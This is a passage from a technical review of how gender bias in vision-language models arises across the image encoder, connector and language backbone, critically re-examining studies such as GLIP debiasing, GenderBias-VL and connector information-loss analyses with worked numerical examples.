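| Mask people in the image | 0.967 | 32.6% | 0.664 | 13.0% |
| Replace gender words in the text | 1.212 | 15.5% | 0.720 | 5.6% |
| Masking, through fusion heads only | 1.174 | 18.1% | 0.681 | 10.8% |
| Word replacement, through fusion heads only | 1.245 | 13.2% | 0.759 | 0.5% |

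(The abstract gives 12.63% for masking on PASCAL-SENTENCE, but the scores work out to 13.0%.)

On both datasets, masking people reduced the score slightly more than twice as much as replacing words did. Weng and colleagues conclude that image features are the main contributor to the bias and that the image encoder contributes more than the text encoder or the fusion module.

The claim about the fusion module is not well supported. The heads in the image encoder reportedly reproduce about 53% of the masking effect. The fusion heads reproduce 55.7% of the drop on MSCOCO (0.260 of 0.467 points) and about 83% of the drop on PASCAL-SENTENCE.

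Ranking these two modules makes little sense because, as in LLaVA, the image signal passes through one and then the other. The same effect can therefore count toward both, which is why 53% and 55.7% add up to more than 100%.

The researchers also changed heads in both encoders at once, in a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the layers. Changing both produced a larger reduction than changing either alone, but a smaller one than the two separate reductions added together. As in the hypothetical hospital example, the two effects overlap, so each side's share depends on which one researchers change first.

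Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that the image and text biases are aligned. That may be true on average, but their score is a sum of absolute gaps over dozens of objects, so image and text could bias the model in opposite directions for some objects while the total still falls.

### Repairing each side

Masking people would not work as a repair because a detector also needs to find people, so Weng and colleagues tried to obscure gender instead. For images, one small network finds each face and another predicts its gender. The system then pastes a stock face of the other gender over it, runs both versions of the picture through the encoder, and averages their features. For text, it swaps words such as "man" and "woman" and averages the features of the two versions.

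| Version of GLIP | MSCOCO bias | Reduction | PASCAL-SENTENCE bias | Reduction | MSCOCO accuracy | LVIS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.434 | | 0.763 | | 46.6 | 17.6 |
| Gender blurred in images | 1.118 | 22.0% | 0.694 | 9.0% | 46.2 | 17.3 |
| Gender blurred in text | 1.322 | 7.8% | 0.754 | 1.2% | 46.6 | 17.6 |

The image repair lowers average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, by 0.4 points on MSCOCO and 0.3 on LVIS, a benchmark with many rarer objects. In the first version of Weng and colleagues' paper, it also lowered average precision on PASCAL-SENTENCE from 68.4 to 68.3.

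This comparison is fairer than the one between masking and word replacement, because both repairs average a female and a male version of the input. It favours the image side even more, by nearly three to one on MSCOCO. However, the pasted face may change the picture in ways unrelated to gender. Pasting in a stock face of the same gender would have been a good control, but the paper does not report one.

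### How much of the score is noise?

Chance differences between two groups of pictures always add to the bias score, so in practice it can't reach zero. Weng and colleagues showed this by randomly splitting the pictures of men into two halves and scoring one half against the other, and they did the same with pictures of women. On MSCOCO, the score was 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, the scores were 0.341 and 0.381, nearly half of the 0.763 they measured between men and women.

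The average of the two random splits gives a rough noise floor of 0.32 for MSCOCO and 0.36 for PASCAL-SENTENCE. If the original score is B, the score after a change is B′ and the floor is F, the reduction above the floor is

$$R=\frac{B-B'}{B-F}$$

For masking on MSCOCO, this is 0.467 divided by 1.115, or 42%.

| Change | MSCOCO, as reported | MSCOCO, above floor | PASCAL-SENTENCE, as reported | PASCAL-SENTENCE, above floor |
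|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask people | 33% | 42% | 13% | 25% |
| Replace gender words | 15% | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| Blur gender in images | 22% | 28% | 9% | 17% |
| Blur gender in text | 8% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The correction makes every reduction larger, but the ratio between the image and text reductions stays the same because the floor changes only the denominator. The correction therefore doesn't affect the conclusion that images matter more.

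The corrected figures are probably somewhat too high. Each half of a random split has fewer pictures than the full group, so its rates are noisier. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, the floors for the full groups would be about 0.23 and 0.26, and masking would remove 39% and 20% of the score above those floors. Chance differences also add less to a score when the real gaps are large.

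Blurring gender in the text lowered the PASCAL-SENTENCE score by only 0.009. With no reported margin of error, an effect this small is hard to distinguish from noise.

### Is the comparison between image and text fair?

GLIP's text input in this experiment was only a list of categories, such as "teddy bear", "handbag" and "skateboard". Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this simple format probably made the text effect smaller. A caption like "a woman is cooking for her children" would give the text encoder much more information.

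It is also unclear what the word replacement changed. The paper's abbreviated sample prompt contains neither "man" nor "woman", and the researchers do not explain where these words appeared. If every prompt contained both words, the text gave no clue about the person pictured. The replacement was a more meaningful test if each prompt contained only the correct word, because the text then revealed the person's gender.

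Masking a whole person, by contrast, is a drastic change because it removes the face, the posture and everything the person is wearing. This can shrink the bias score without making the detector less biased in relative terms. Suppose GLIP wrongly reports a tie in 10% of pictures of men and 5% of pictures of women. If masking the people halves both rates, the gap falls from 5 points to 2.5, but GLIP still makes the mistake twice as often for men. Masking an equally large area of background would show how much of the reduction comes from simply hiding part of the picture.

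With the people masked, the MSCOCO score was still 0.967, about three times the noise floor. Their outlines and any gender words in the text could still give clues about gender. But much of the remaining gap probably comes from the surroundings, a problem that Hirota and colleagues found in a gender-labelled version of the same photographs. GLIP could falsely detect more ovens and forks in pictures of women just because more of those pictures show kitchens.

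The experiment shows only that in GLIP, with a list of categories as text, removing people from the picture reduces the gap in false positives more than removing gender words from the text does. The face-swapping result makes it more likely that visible gender is part of the reason. Neither result shows that the image encoder is the source of the association, and neither does swapping an encoder's output.

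### From a detector to an assistant

These results may not carry over to LMMs such as LLaVA. GLIP's text encoder only has to represent the names of objects so that the detector can match them to regions. An LMM's language backbone generates the whole answer, so stereotypes learned from text can affect the output in many more ways. The errors also differ, since GLIP might detect a nonexistent handbag next to a woman, while an LMM might call a female doctor a nurse.

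Newer studies of LMMs disagree on whether the image or text side contributes more. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how generated stories change with the user's gender. The gender bias score was 27.32 when a picture revealed the user's gender to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 21.43 when a sentence revealed it to the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. Pictures may trigger stereotypes more strongly, but the gap could also come from differences in the two models' training.

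*Edu-MMBias* (2026) similarly found negligible bias with text descriptions and much more with images. It attributes this to images bypassing safety training that works on text. If so, the stereotype could still be in the language backbone, with the image only triggering it.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead attributes bias mainly to language. When a prompt mentions a disability, models tend to add assumptions that the picture does not support. The researchers base this attribution on their interpretation of the models' answers, and they leave analysis of what the models attend to for future work.

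Language can outweigh a picture even when the model recognises what the picture shows. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Some women are playing ___ on the beach" about a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They examined cases where a model kept the wrong answer it had given without the picture. In these cases, four models still recognised the correct object or activity 64% to 93% of the time, and correctly answered questions about who was doing what 74% to 89% of the time. But they rejected the false alternative, such as women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time.

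A general tendency to say "yes" could explain part of this pattern, because the correct answer was "yes" to questions about what the picture showed and "no" to those about the false alternative. The study also concerns ordinary mistakes rather than social stereotypes. Even so, it shows that a model can detect the relevant evidence and still give an answer that conflicts with it.

*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied a method credited to Weng and colleagues to three LMMs, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Shikra, as a baseline. Each model was tested on three datasets, and scores got worse in all nine comparisons. On a scale where 1 means no gender bias, LLaVA's score on FACET fell from 0.9274 to 0.7372.

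This is weak evidence against repairing the image side. The *ViD* paper describes the method as amplifying signals from the image, whereas the original method blurs gender in the image features, so the two may not be the same. The *ViD* evaluation also checks whether the model names the person's gender correctly. A repair that blurs gender would probably do badly on that test, even if it made the model less likely to call a female doctor a nurse.

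## Does an encoder's bias predict the bias of the system built on it?

An encoder's bias closely predicts the results of a system that uses the encoder's vectors directly, such as an image search engine. The link is much weaker when a language model writes the answer. The two main studies of such systems conclude that the encoder's bias has little influence on the answers. That may be true, but much of the link's apparent weakness could come from how the studies measured it.

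### Searching with the encoder's own vectors

Ghate and colleagues tested whether associations in a model's vectors reappear when the same model searches for text or pictures. They used a small and a large CLIP model, plus BLIP-2 as a matching model. In one experiment, they took 1,000 portraits from each of six groups, such as Black women and Asian men, and scored each one with a single-image version of the embedding association test. The test compared the portrait with the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words in a human-rated lexicon, each placed in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy." A negative score means the portrait lies closer to the negative words. They then used each portrait to search about 20,000 rated words and averaged the ratings of the top 500 results.

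Portraits with lower scores retrieved more negative words, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Across all 114 analyses, including searches from text to pictures, the average was 0.83. Some of these analyses were baselines, such as checking whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, but the four experiments on social groups averaged 0.82.

A high correlation is partly a result of the method, because the score and the search results both come from cosine similarities between the same vectors. It mainly shows that a test with 50 words predicts the results of a search over 20,000. The researchers also calculated each correlation within one group, so it measures differences between individual portraits. A model that treated all six groups equally on average could still produce a correlation of 0.83.

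The link was weaker for some groups than for others. When the researchers searched for pictures using phrases that name a group, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. They suggest that Asian men and Black men appear less often in the training data, but they base this on word counts from Google Books, which the models were not trained on.

Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their design "does not fully establish causality", but they defend the word "propagation" because they controlled the inputs closely. In this kind of system, little else could produce the bias, since only a ranking comes between the vectors and the search results. An assistant like LLaVA adds a connector and a language backbone, and either could change the result.

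### The same pictures shown to encoders and assistants

In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared encoders with the LMMs built on them. They used one image model to generate pictures of people at work and another to change each person's gender while keeping most of the picture the same. Each question offers two occupations that look alike, one employing mostly men and the other mostly women, such as aircraft pilot and flight attendant. The benchmark has 34,581 pairs of questions that differ only in gender, covering 177 occupations in 486 occupation pairs.

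Let b(o) be the average change in the probability of the correct occupation o when the person is a man instead of a woman. For a mostly male occupation m paired with a mostly female occupation f, the bias is

$$B(m,f)=\tfrac12\,[\,b(m)-b(f)\,]$$

Suppose a model recognises pilots with 70% probability when they are men and 60% when they are women, so b is 0.10. For flight attendants, the figures are 55% and 75%, so b is −0.20. The bias of the pair, B, is then 0.15. The overall score is the average absolute value of B over all 486 pairs. A second version counts changes in the chosen answer instead of changes in probability.

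Xiao and colleagues ran three versions of the test. In the visual version, they asked for "the person's occupation", so only the picture revealed gender. In the language version, they greyed out the person and stated the gender in the question. In the combined version, both the picture and the question gave the gender. Across the three, the overall bias of 15 open models averaged 3.09 percentage points. The largest bias was 37 points, for dentist and dental hygienist. On ten of the most biased pairs, Gemini-Pro was nearly three times as biased as GPT-4o. In the journal version, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 19 open models.

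The table compares two encoders with LMMs built on them, using the visual test and the version of the measure that counts changed answers. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 use EVA-G, a relative of CLIP, and the other LMMs use CLIP ViT-L. The last column shows whether the occupation pairs with the most bias in the encoder also have the most bias in the LMM.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gap between option orders | Overall bias | Correlation with encoder's bias |
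|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 79.5% | | 9.1 | |
| EVA-G | 79.7% | | 8.1 | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 95.6 points | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 56.1% | 84.0 points | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.9% | 79.3 points | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 64.0% | 68.9 points | 3.3 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 68.8% | 56.7 points | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.6% | 13.6 points | 5.7 | 0.44 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78.1% | 8.1 points | 9.9 | 0.52 |

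The encoders are more biased than every LMM except InternLM-XComposer2. The correlation between encoder bias and LMM bias averages only 0.26. EVA-G and InstructBLIP showed bias on mostly different questions, with 874 biased samples in common, or 11%.

That overlap is low but probably not random. If the 11% is a share of all samples on which either model was biased, the total is about 7,900 samples, and chance alone would produce an overlap of at most about 600 samples.

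### The argument for the language backbone

Within each LMM, the visual and language tests agreed much better. Their correlation across occupations averaged 0.77 over 14 models (the researchers excluded one that did worse than guessing). If a picture of a woman made a model less likely to answer "pilot", the word "female" usually did too.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the language backbone, which reasons about words and converted pictures in the same way, so a stereotype stored there would affect both tests. On this view, the weak link with CLIP is further evidence, because models that share an image encoder with CLIP still have a different pattern of bias.

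The explanation is plausible, but the tests could agree without a shared source. Captions and ordinary text both describe a world in which most pilots are men, so an image encoder and a language model could learn the same stereotype separately. The models' biases correlated at 0.68 with the actual share of men and women in each US occupation. If the visual and language biases each follow those statistics about that closely, that alone would make them correlate at roughly 0.46 (0.68 × 0.68). The rest could come from the backbone or from features the two tests share, including the answer options and the background of the pictures.

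### Models that hardly use the picture

Low accuracy explains much of the weak link with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 52.2% accuracy, but its accuracy differs by 95.6 points depending on which option comes first. It must therefore be right almost every time in one order and about 4% of the time in the other, which means it picks the same position for nearly every question. Such a model can't show much gender bias, whatever its image encoder has learned, so we can infer almost nothing about the encoder from its correlation of zero.

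The other LMMs fit this explanation. Models that are more accurate and less sensitive to option order have a stronger link with the encoder, and the rank correlation between accuracy and the strength of that link is 0.96 across the seven models. The two models that handle both orders reasonably well have correlations with the encoder of 0.44 and 0.52, about twice the average of 0.26 that Xiao and colleagues emphasise. The seven models come from different developers, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the average clearly mixes models that answer the question with models that mostly don't.

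Option order also weakens their conclusion that more capable models are more biased. A model that always picks the first option scores zero for bias and 50% for accuracy, so bias scores will tend to rise as models start to use the picture.

The benchmark is especially likely to cause this problem because it deliberately pairs similar occupations. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) asked models to match pictures of birds and other subjects with descriptions. LLaVA-1.5-13B chose each letter about as often as it should have when the options were easy to tell apart, but when they were very similar, it chose "A" nearly three times as often as it should have, even when "A" came last in the list.

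Option order also affects more recent models. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested seven vision-language models and found that reversing the order of the options changed 30% to 45% of answers on MMMU and 3.5% to 36% on the other datasets. But a model's general tendency can be visible despite order effects. In *SDGBiasBench* (2026), a benchmark about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, changing the order or labels of the options changed how often InstructBLIP-7B chose each type of answer, but optimistic answers remained the most common.

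Even in the accurate models, measurement noise lowers the correlation. If R is the reliability of each measure, meaning how well it would agree with a repeat of itself on new questions, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{encoder}}\,R_{\text{LMM}}}$$

If the two bias measures had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would produce a measured correlation of about 0.44. The actual reliabilities are unknown, but they may be low because each occupation pair has only about 71 question pairs. Comparing scores from two halves of the questions would give an estimate of the reliabilities.

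### Different tests for the encoder and the assistant

CLIP's score on this benchmark depends partly on its text encoder, which the LMMs lack, so their scores could correlate weakly with CLIP's even if the LMMs inherited every association in the image vectors. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, a 2024 study of 22 assistants, similarly notes that these assistants need a different test from the one for image and text embeddings.

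The format also affects which pairs look most biased. Suppose seeing a man always adds the same amount of evidence for "pilot", enough to raise a 50% probability to 60%. If the model's probability is already 95%, the same evidence raises it only to about 97%. Measured bias is therefore largest where a model's probability is near 50%, and this may happen on different pictures for CLIP and an LMM.

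CLIP's score may also be higher because the researchers used CLIP to build the benchmark. They used it to choose occupations that it rated as similar and to discard pictures in which it did not detect the intended gender. Both steps favour questions on which gender could change CLIP's answer.

Finally, the edited pictures may differ in more than gender. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues edit only the face because clothing and background are otherwise hard to separate from gender and race. If an edit turns a uniform into a dress, CLIP and the LMM may both change their answers because of the clothing, which would raise the correlation without any stereotype passing between them. A control could compare each LMM with an encoder it doesn't use. If InstructBLIP's bias matched CLIP ViT-L's as closely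 as that of its own encoder, EVA-G, the correlation would probably come from the pictures.

### Why 0.77 and 0.26 are not comparable

The 0.77 and 0.26 figures measure different things, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence for the backbone than it looks. The first is based on probabilities and compares occupations, while the second is based on changed answers and compares occupation pairs.

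Comparing occupations makes agreement easier to find. Imagine two measures that agree only that mostly male jobs are male and mostly female jobs are female. Each gives the male jobs an average bias of +5 points and the female jobs −5, and the remaining variation between jobs is random, with a standard deviation of 3. Across occupations, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{5^2}{5^2+3^2}\approx 0.74$$

Across pairs, the same two measures have a correlation of zero. Every pair combines a male job with a female one, so every pair has an average bias of 5 and only the random part varies. Two systems could therefore share the basic stereotype but have a correlation of about 0.74 by one method and zero by the other.

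This does not show that the link between CLIP and the LMMs is as strong as the link between the visual and language tests. Researchers would have to calculate both links the same way to compare them, preferably using only models that handle both option orders.

### Ten encoders joined to one language model

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided many of these problems by building their own LMMs. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar general accuracy (60% to 65%) but different amounts of bias. They joined each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the connector, with the same data and settings every time.

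Choosing encoders of similar accuracy matters because *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* often found correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between CLIP models' bias and their performance. If accuracy varied, a better encoder could both have a higher bias score and change the LMM's bias, and the two biases would correlate even if the encoder's had no effect on the LMM's.

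To measure bias in the encoders, the researchers compared how often the encoder found a picture's correct caption among its top five results for different groups. They also measured how skewed the search results were for descriptions that don't mention a group. They tested the finished LMMs on visual question answering and captioning, where they compared the quality of answers or captions between groups and measured stereotyping, for example by how well a classifier could guess gender from a caption.

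Most of the 28 correlations between encoder bias and LMM bias were weak. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the LMM, was 0.61 (p = 0.06). When an encoder did better on pictures of men than of women, the LMM built on it did not reliably show the same gap.

Transfer was therefore inconsistent, but ten models are too few to rule it out. With so few, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach statistical significance only about 30% of the time, and an observed correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Several of the measures also assess the quality of answers for each group rather than biased associations in the sense used here.

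The encoder's bias is also hard to summarise in one number. Ramos and colleagues sorted photographs into clusters and measured the bias of all 29 CLIP models on each cluster. Overall gender bias correlated at 0.59 with gender bias on watermarked pictures, but at −0.01 on sports pictures and −0.12 on pictures with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on the guitar pictures. An overall score may therefore fail to predict an LMM's bias just because the LMM was tested on different pictures.

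Ramos and colleagues instead attribute the weak correlations to the frozen language model. They argue that because it is frozen, training pushes every connector toward the same set of vectors, which removes differences between the encoders. To test this, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures within each model, then compared these lists of similarities between models. Agreement rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after the connector.

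This measure can rise even if the models don't converge. Suppose the similarities of three pairs of pictures are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 in one model and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 in another. The models' agreement is 0.61. If each connector then adds the same large component to all of its vectors, the similarities become 0.92, 0.98 and 0.95 in one model and 0.98, 0.92 and 0.95 in the other. Agreement rises to 0.999, although the models still rank the pairs in opposite orders. Subtracting each model's average similarity before comparing the lists would remove this effect.

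### Correlation across models and causal transfer

A correlation across models shows whether systems built on more biased encoders tend to be more biased. Causal transfer means that changing an association in the encoder would change the system's answers, and either can occur without the other.

LMMs can inherit all of their encoders' bias even when the two biases are uncorrelated across models. If ten encoders all link women with nursing equally strongly, the ten LMMs built on them could inherit the whole association, but a correlation would not show this because the encoders' bias does not vary. This is a realistic concern for encoders trained on similar web captions.

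A correlation can also appear without transfer. Steed, Panda and colleagues showed this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) by further training RoBERTa, a text-only model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies. Across 28 occupations, bias before this training correlated at 0.43 with bias after it. But when they reduced the original bias, the final bias hardly changed. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even a network with no pretraining developed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations. The biographies contained the same stereotypes as the pretraining text, which explained most of the correlation.

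The same could happen in an LMM if the backbone's text or the instruction data contains the same stereotypes as CLIP's captions. But the result may not carry over directly, because Steed and colleagues retrained the whole model for one narrow task, whereas LLaVA's image encoder stays frozen.

Further pretraining can also change a system's behavior in ways that correlations between its bias before and after task training don't reveal. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, studied three families of models that fuse image and text. How much a model exaggerated gender patterns after pretraining did not predict how much it did so after training on specific tasks. Yet when the researchers continued pretraining with gender-neutral captions, replacing "a woman walking her dog" with "a person walking their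 dog", the gaps between groups in question answering and retrieval shrank for most of the models. They also trained the original models further on ordinary captions, to separate the effect of neutral wording from that of longer training.

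## What does the connector do to biased associations?

Connectors can pass on most of the information in a picture, but no published study seems to have measured what they do to biased associations. A connector might preserve or discard the gender information that the encoder supplies. It might also associate that information with a job, but general research on connectors offers almost no evidence on whether this happens.

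### Two kinds of connector

LLaVA's connector is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that converts each patch vector separately, using the same weights every time. For patch vector v with subscript i, its output is

$$p_i=W_2\,\sigma(W_1v_i+b_1)+b_2$$

The matrix W₁ expands the vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, σ is a simple nonlinear function, W₂ mixes the 4,096 numbers again, and the b terms are learned constants. The connector has about 21 million parameters. It processes each patch separately, so it can't carry information from the face to the coat. It can only rework what the encoder has already put into the coat's vector, which may include traces of the face. Its output has more numbers than its input, so it doesn't have to discard information.

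In every other layer of a Q-Former, each learned query z with subscript j collects information from the patches:

$$\sum_i a_{ji}\,Vv_i,\qquad a_{ji}=\frac{e^{(Qz_j)\cdot(Kv_i)/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{(Qz_j)\cdot(Kv_m)/\sqrt d}}$$

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors in the dot product. The weights a add up to 1, so a query might take 70% of its information from the coat, 20% from the stethoscope and 10% from the face. The queries also exchange information with each other, and a final linear layer converts them to the length of the backbone's word vectors. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the encoder, the Q-Former in *BLIP-2* reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. If no query attends to the face, information about gender may be lost unless other patches also carry it.

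The Q-Former has more opportunity than LLaVA's MLP to learn associations of its own. Its developers first train it without the language backbone, on 129 million captioned images, over 200 times as many as the MLP is trained on before the backbone starts training. One of its three training tasks is to match images with captions, so it could learn the same gender shortcut as CLIP. The captions may add to the problem. A captioning model generates ten for each web image, CLIP ranks them along with the original, and the developers keep the top two. If CLIP ranks stereotyped captions higher, more of them will end up in the training data.

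The Q-Former connector in InstructBLIP (Dai et al.) receives the question as well as the image features. It might therefore extract features of a coat and stethoscope when the question is about someone's job, and features of the face when the question is about gender. Any measurement of its output applies only to the question the researcher asked.

### How a connector could add a stereotype

Consider a hypothetical encoder that describes each picture with two numbers, one for hospital work (h) and one for gender (g). A female doctor has the vector (1, 0.5) and a male doctor (1, −0.5). The backbone's input vectors have three numbers, with "doctor" at (1, 0, 0) and "nurse" at (0, 1, 0). Connector A turns each picture into (0.5h, 0.5h, g), and connector B turns it into (0.5h − 0.2g, 0.5h + 0.2g, g). The dot products between the converted pictures and the two words are:

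| Picture | A, "doctor" | A, "nurse" | B, "doctor" | B, "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Man | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The encoder and the words are the same in both cases, but connector B moves the image of the woman toward "nurse" and the image of the man toward "doctor". Training could produce this result if the captions use "nurse" more often for women than for men. While the backbone is frozen, the connector can make those captions more likely by moving images of women toward "nurse".

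Connector B loses no information. The third number still holds gender and the first two add up to h, which is enough to recover the encoder's vector exactly. A study that measures only information loss would therefore find none in either connector.

### What survives the conversion

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues measured how much three connectors change the similarities between pictures. For each picture x, they found its k nearest neighbours among the encoder's vectors and again among the connector's output vectors, then calculated the share that appeared in both sets:

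$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

They also used the vectors to search for pictures of the same bird species and trained a separate network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The table gives the neighbour overlap for the bird pictures with k = 100, the search success rate within the five nearest pictures, and the reconstruction error on COCO photographs.

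| Model | Vectors before | Vectors after | Neighbours kept | Search before | Search after | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% | 1.069 |

Idefics2 compresses the picture through learned queries, much as a Q-Former does, while Qwen2.5-VL merges groups of four neighbouring patches. LLaVA's search success fell by about a fifth. (The text of the paper says 41.4%, which doesn't match its own search results.)

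Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a more reassuring result in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, where they trained linear probes to classify pictures before and after the connector of LLaVA-13B. Accuracy fell by less than 2% in relative terms on all three datasets, from 96.27% to 96.15% on CIFAR-10, from 81.78% to 81.02% on CIFAR-100 and from 71.97% to 70.83% on ImageNet.

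Both results can be right, because a connector can rearrange neighbours without losing information. Suppose an encoder represents each picture with two numbers, one for gender and one for background. A woman in a corridor is at (1, 0), a man in the same corridor is at (−1, 0) and a woman on a ward is at (1, 3). The man is the first woman's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 2. If the connector doubles the gender number, the man is 4 away from her, and the woman on the ward, still 3 away, becomes the nearest. With k = 1, the neighbour overlap for the first woman is zero, but a probe can identify gender perfectly both before and after the connector.

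The two studies also measure different kinds of information. A probe can still recognise a cat after fine detail is lost. Li and colleagues describe a photograph in which LLaVA misread the fifth in a row of numbers. The patches showing that number were among the ten hardest to reconstruct. Across a set of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, LLaVA's accuracy was lower when the patches relevant to the question were harder to reconstruct.

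LLaVA's reconstruction error suggests that its connector loses little information. The researchers standardised the vectors, so if the error is an average over all the numbers in them, always guessing the mean would score about 1. LLaVA's error of 0.087 would then mean that about 90% of the variation was recoverable. By the same reasoning, the reconstruction for Qwen2.5-VL was no better than guessing the mean. But its connector must have kept some information, because bird search more than doubled in accuracy after the conversion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a high error comes from the connector or from the limits of the reconstruction network.

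None of these measurements concerns demographic groups. Information about gender can survive the conversion, because the probe that Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained could still detect it at layer 4 of the language backbone. We can't tell from this result whether the connector also changed the link between gender and jobs.

### Distance from the backbone's words

The example with connectors A and B assumed that a picture's distance from a word like "nurse" affects the answer. In real models, converted pictures lie far from the input vectors of words, a separation known as the modality gap. Jing and colleagues compared converted pictures with the word vectors of their captions and found average cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.06. They suggest that the connector may align pictures and words poorly, which may contribute to errors.

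However, input word vectors may be the wrong comparison. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared patch vectors with the vectors that words acquire inside the backbone, which also reflect the surrounding sentence. On average across 15 models, 68% of patch vectors had a neighbour that described the picture sensibly, according to an AI judge, compared with 32% when input word vectors were used. Even before the backbone's first layer, the patch vectors were most similar to word vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. A connector that adds a stereotype may therefore move a picture toward the backbone's representation of "nurse" within a sentence, and a comparison with input word vectors could miss the shift.

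Nearest-text readings can also be skewed by a few text vectors that become the nearest neighbour of most patches regardless of the picture, as Krojer and colleagues report in a November 2026 update. If one of these "hub neighbours" came from a sentence about a woman, many pictures would seem to lean female. Rescaling each dimension removed the hubs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used the *LatentLens* procedure for their gender readings, but pictures without people scored close to zero in their tests, so a constant lean towards one gender is unlikely to explain their results.

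Similarity between image and text vectors inside the backbone also doesn't show that the model uses the picture. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) replaced the connector's output with random noise of the same length in 13 models. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard measures of this similarity did not reliably distinguish the noise from real pictures. The researchers trace this to the backbone's feed-forward blocks, which push image and text vectors in the same few directions whatever they contain.

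If pictures of women moved closer to "nurse" in deeper layers, that alone would be poor evidence of a biased association. Comparing matched pictures of a woman and a man helps somewhat, because a shift that affects both equally can't create a gap between them.

### How the backbone takes up the converted picture

The connector's output may persist through much of the backbone. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) followed image and text vectors through the 18 layers of PaliGemma-3B. The image vectors changed little in the first ten layers and somewhat more after that, but similarity between neighbouring layers was still about 0.91 near layer 15. Attention to the image from the final position, where the model writes its answer, increased in the last few layers. The researchers conclude that the model processes the text first and retrieves visual information late.

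Their main intervention supports this less strongly than it seems to. They overwrote the activations in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4 and measured how much the predicted next-word probabilities changed, with 0 meaning no change. The shift averaged 0.20 when they overwrote image positions and 34.23 when they overwrote text positions. But the text positions include the final one, from which the model directly predicts the next word, whereas changes at image positions can only matter if the few remaining layers use them. A large difference is therefore likely even in a model that takes in the image early. The experiments also used only 100 to 200 samples, and mostly a single question about the number of objects.

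If the late-retrieval account is right, a bias toward "nurse" added by the connector could reach the late layers almost unchanged. But the bias could also change on the way, because the part of a vector that represents gender may be small and can change while the whole vector stays nearly the same. For example, the female signal that Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured at image positions peaked in the middle of the network and then shrank.

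### What existing bias studies leave open

Fraser and Kiritchenko wrote in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) that researchers still had to work out how much bias comes from the language model, the image encoder and multimodal training. Researchers still have to work this out for the connector. No study appears to have probed for gender, race or age both before and after a connector, or to have measured how bias changes when only the connector is swapped.

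Marin-Llobet and colleagues come closest to answering this question. When they gave Qwen2-VL the names of female-stereotyped jobs as text, the female signal grew toward the output, whereas with pictures it collapsed. They conclude that the associations originate in the image encoder rather than the language backbone. But their measurements start after the connector, so an association introduced by the connector would look the same as one from the encoder. The difference between text and pictures could also arise because the backbone processes image vectors differently from words.

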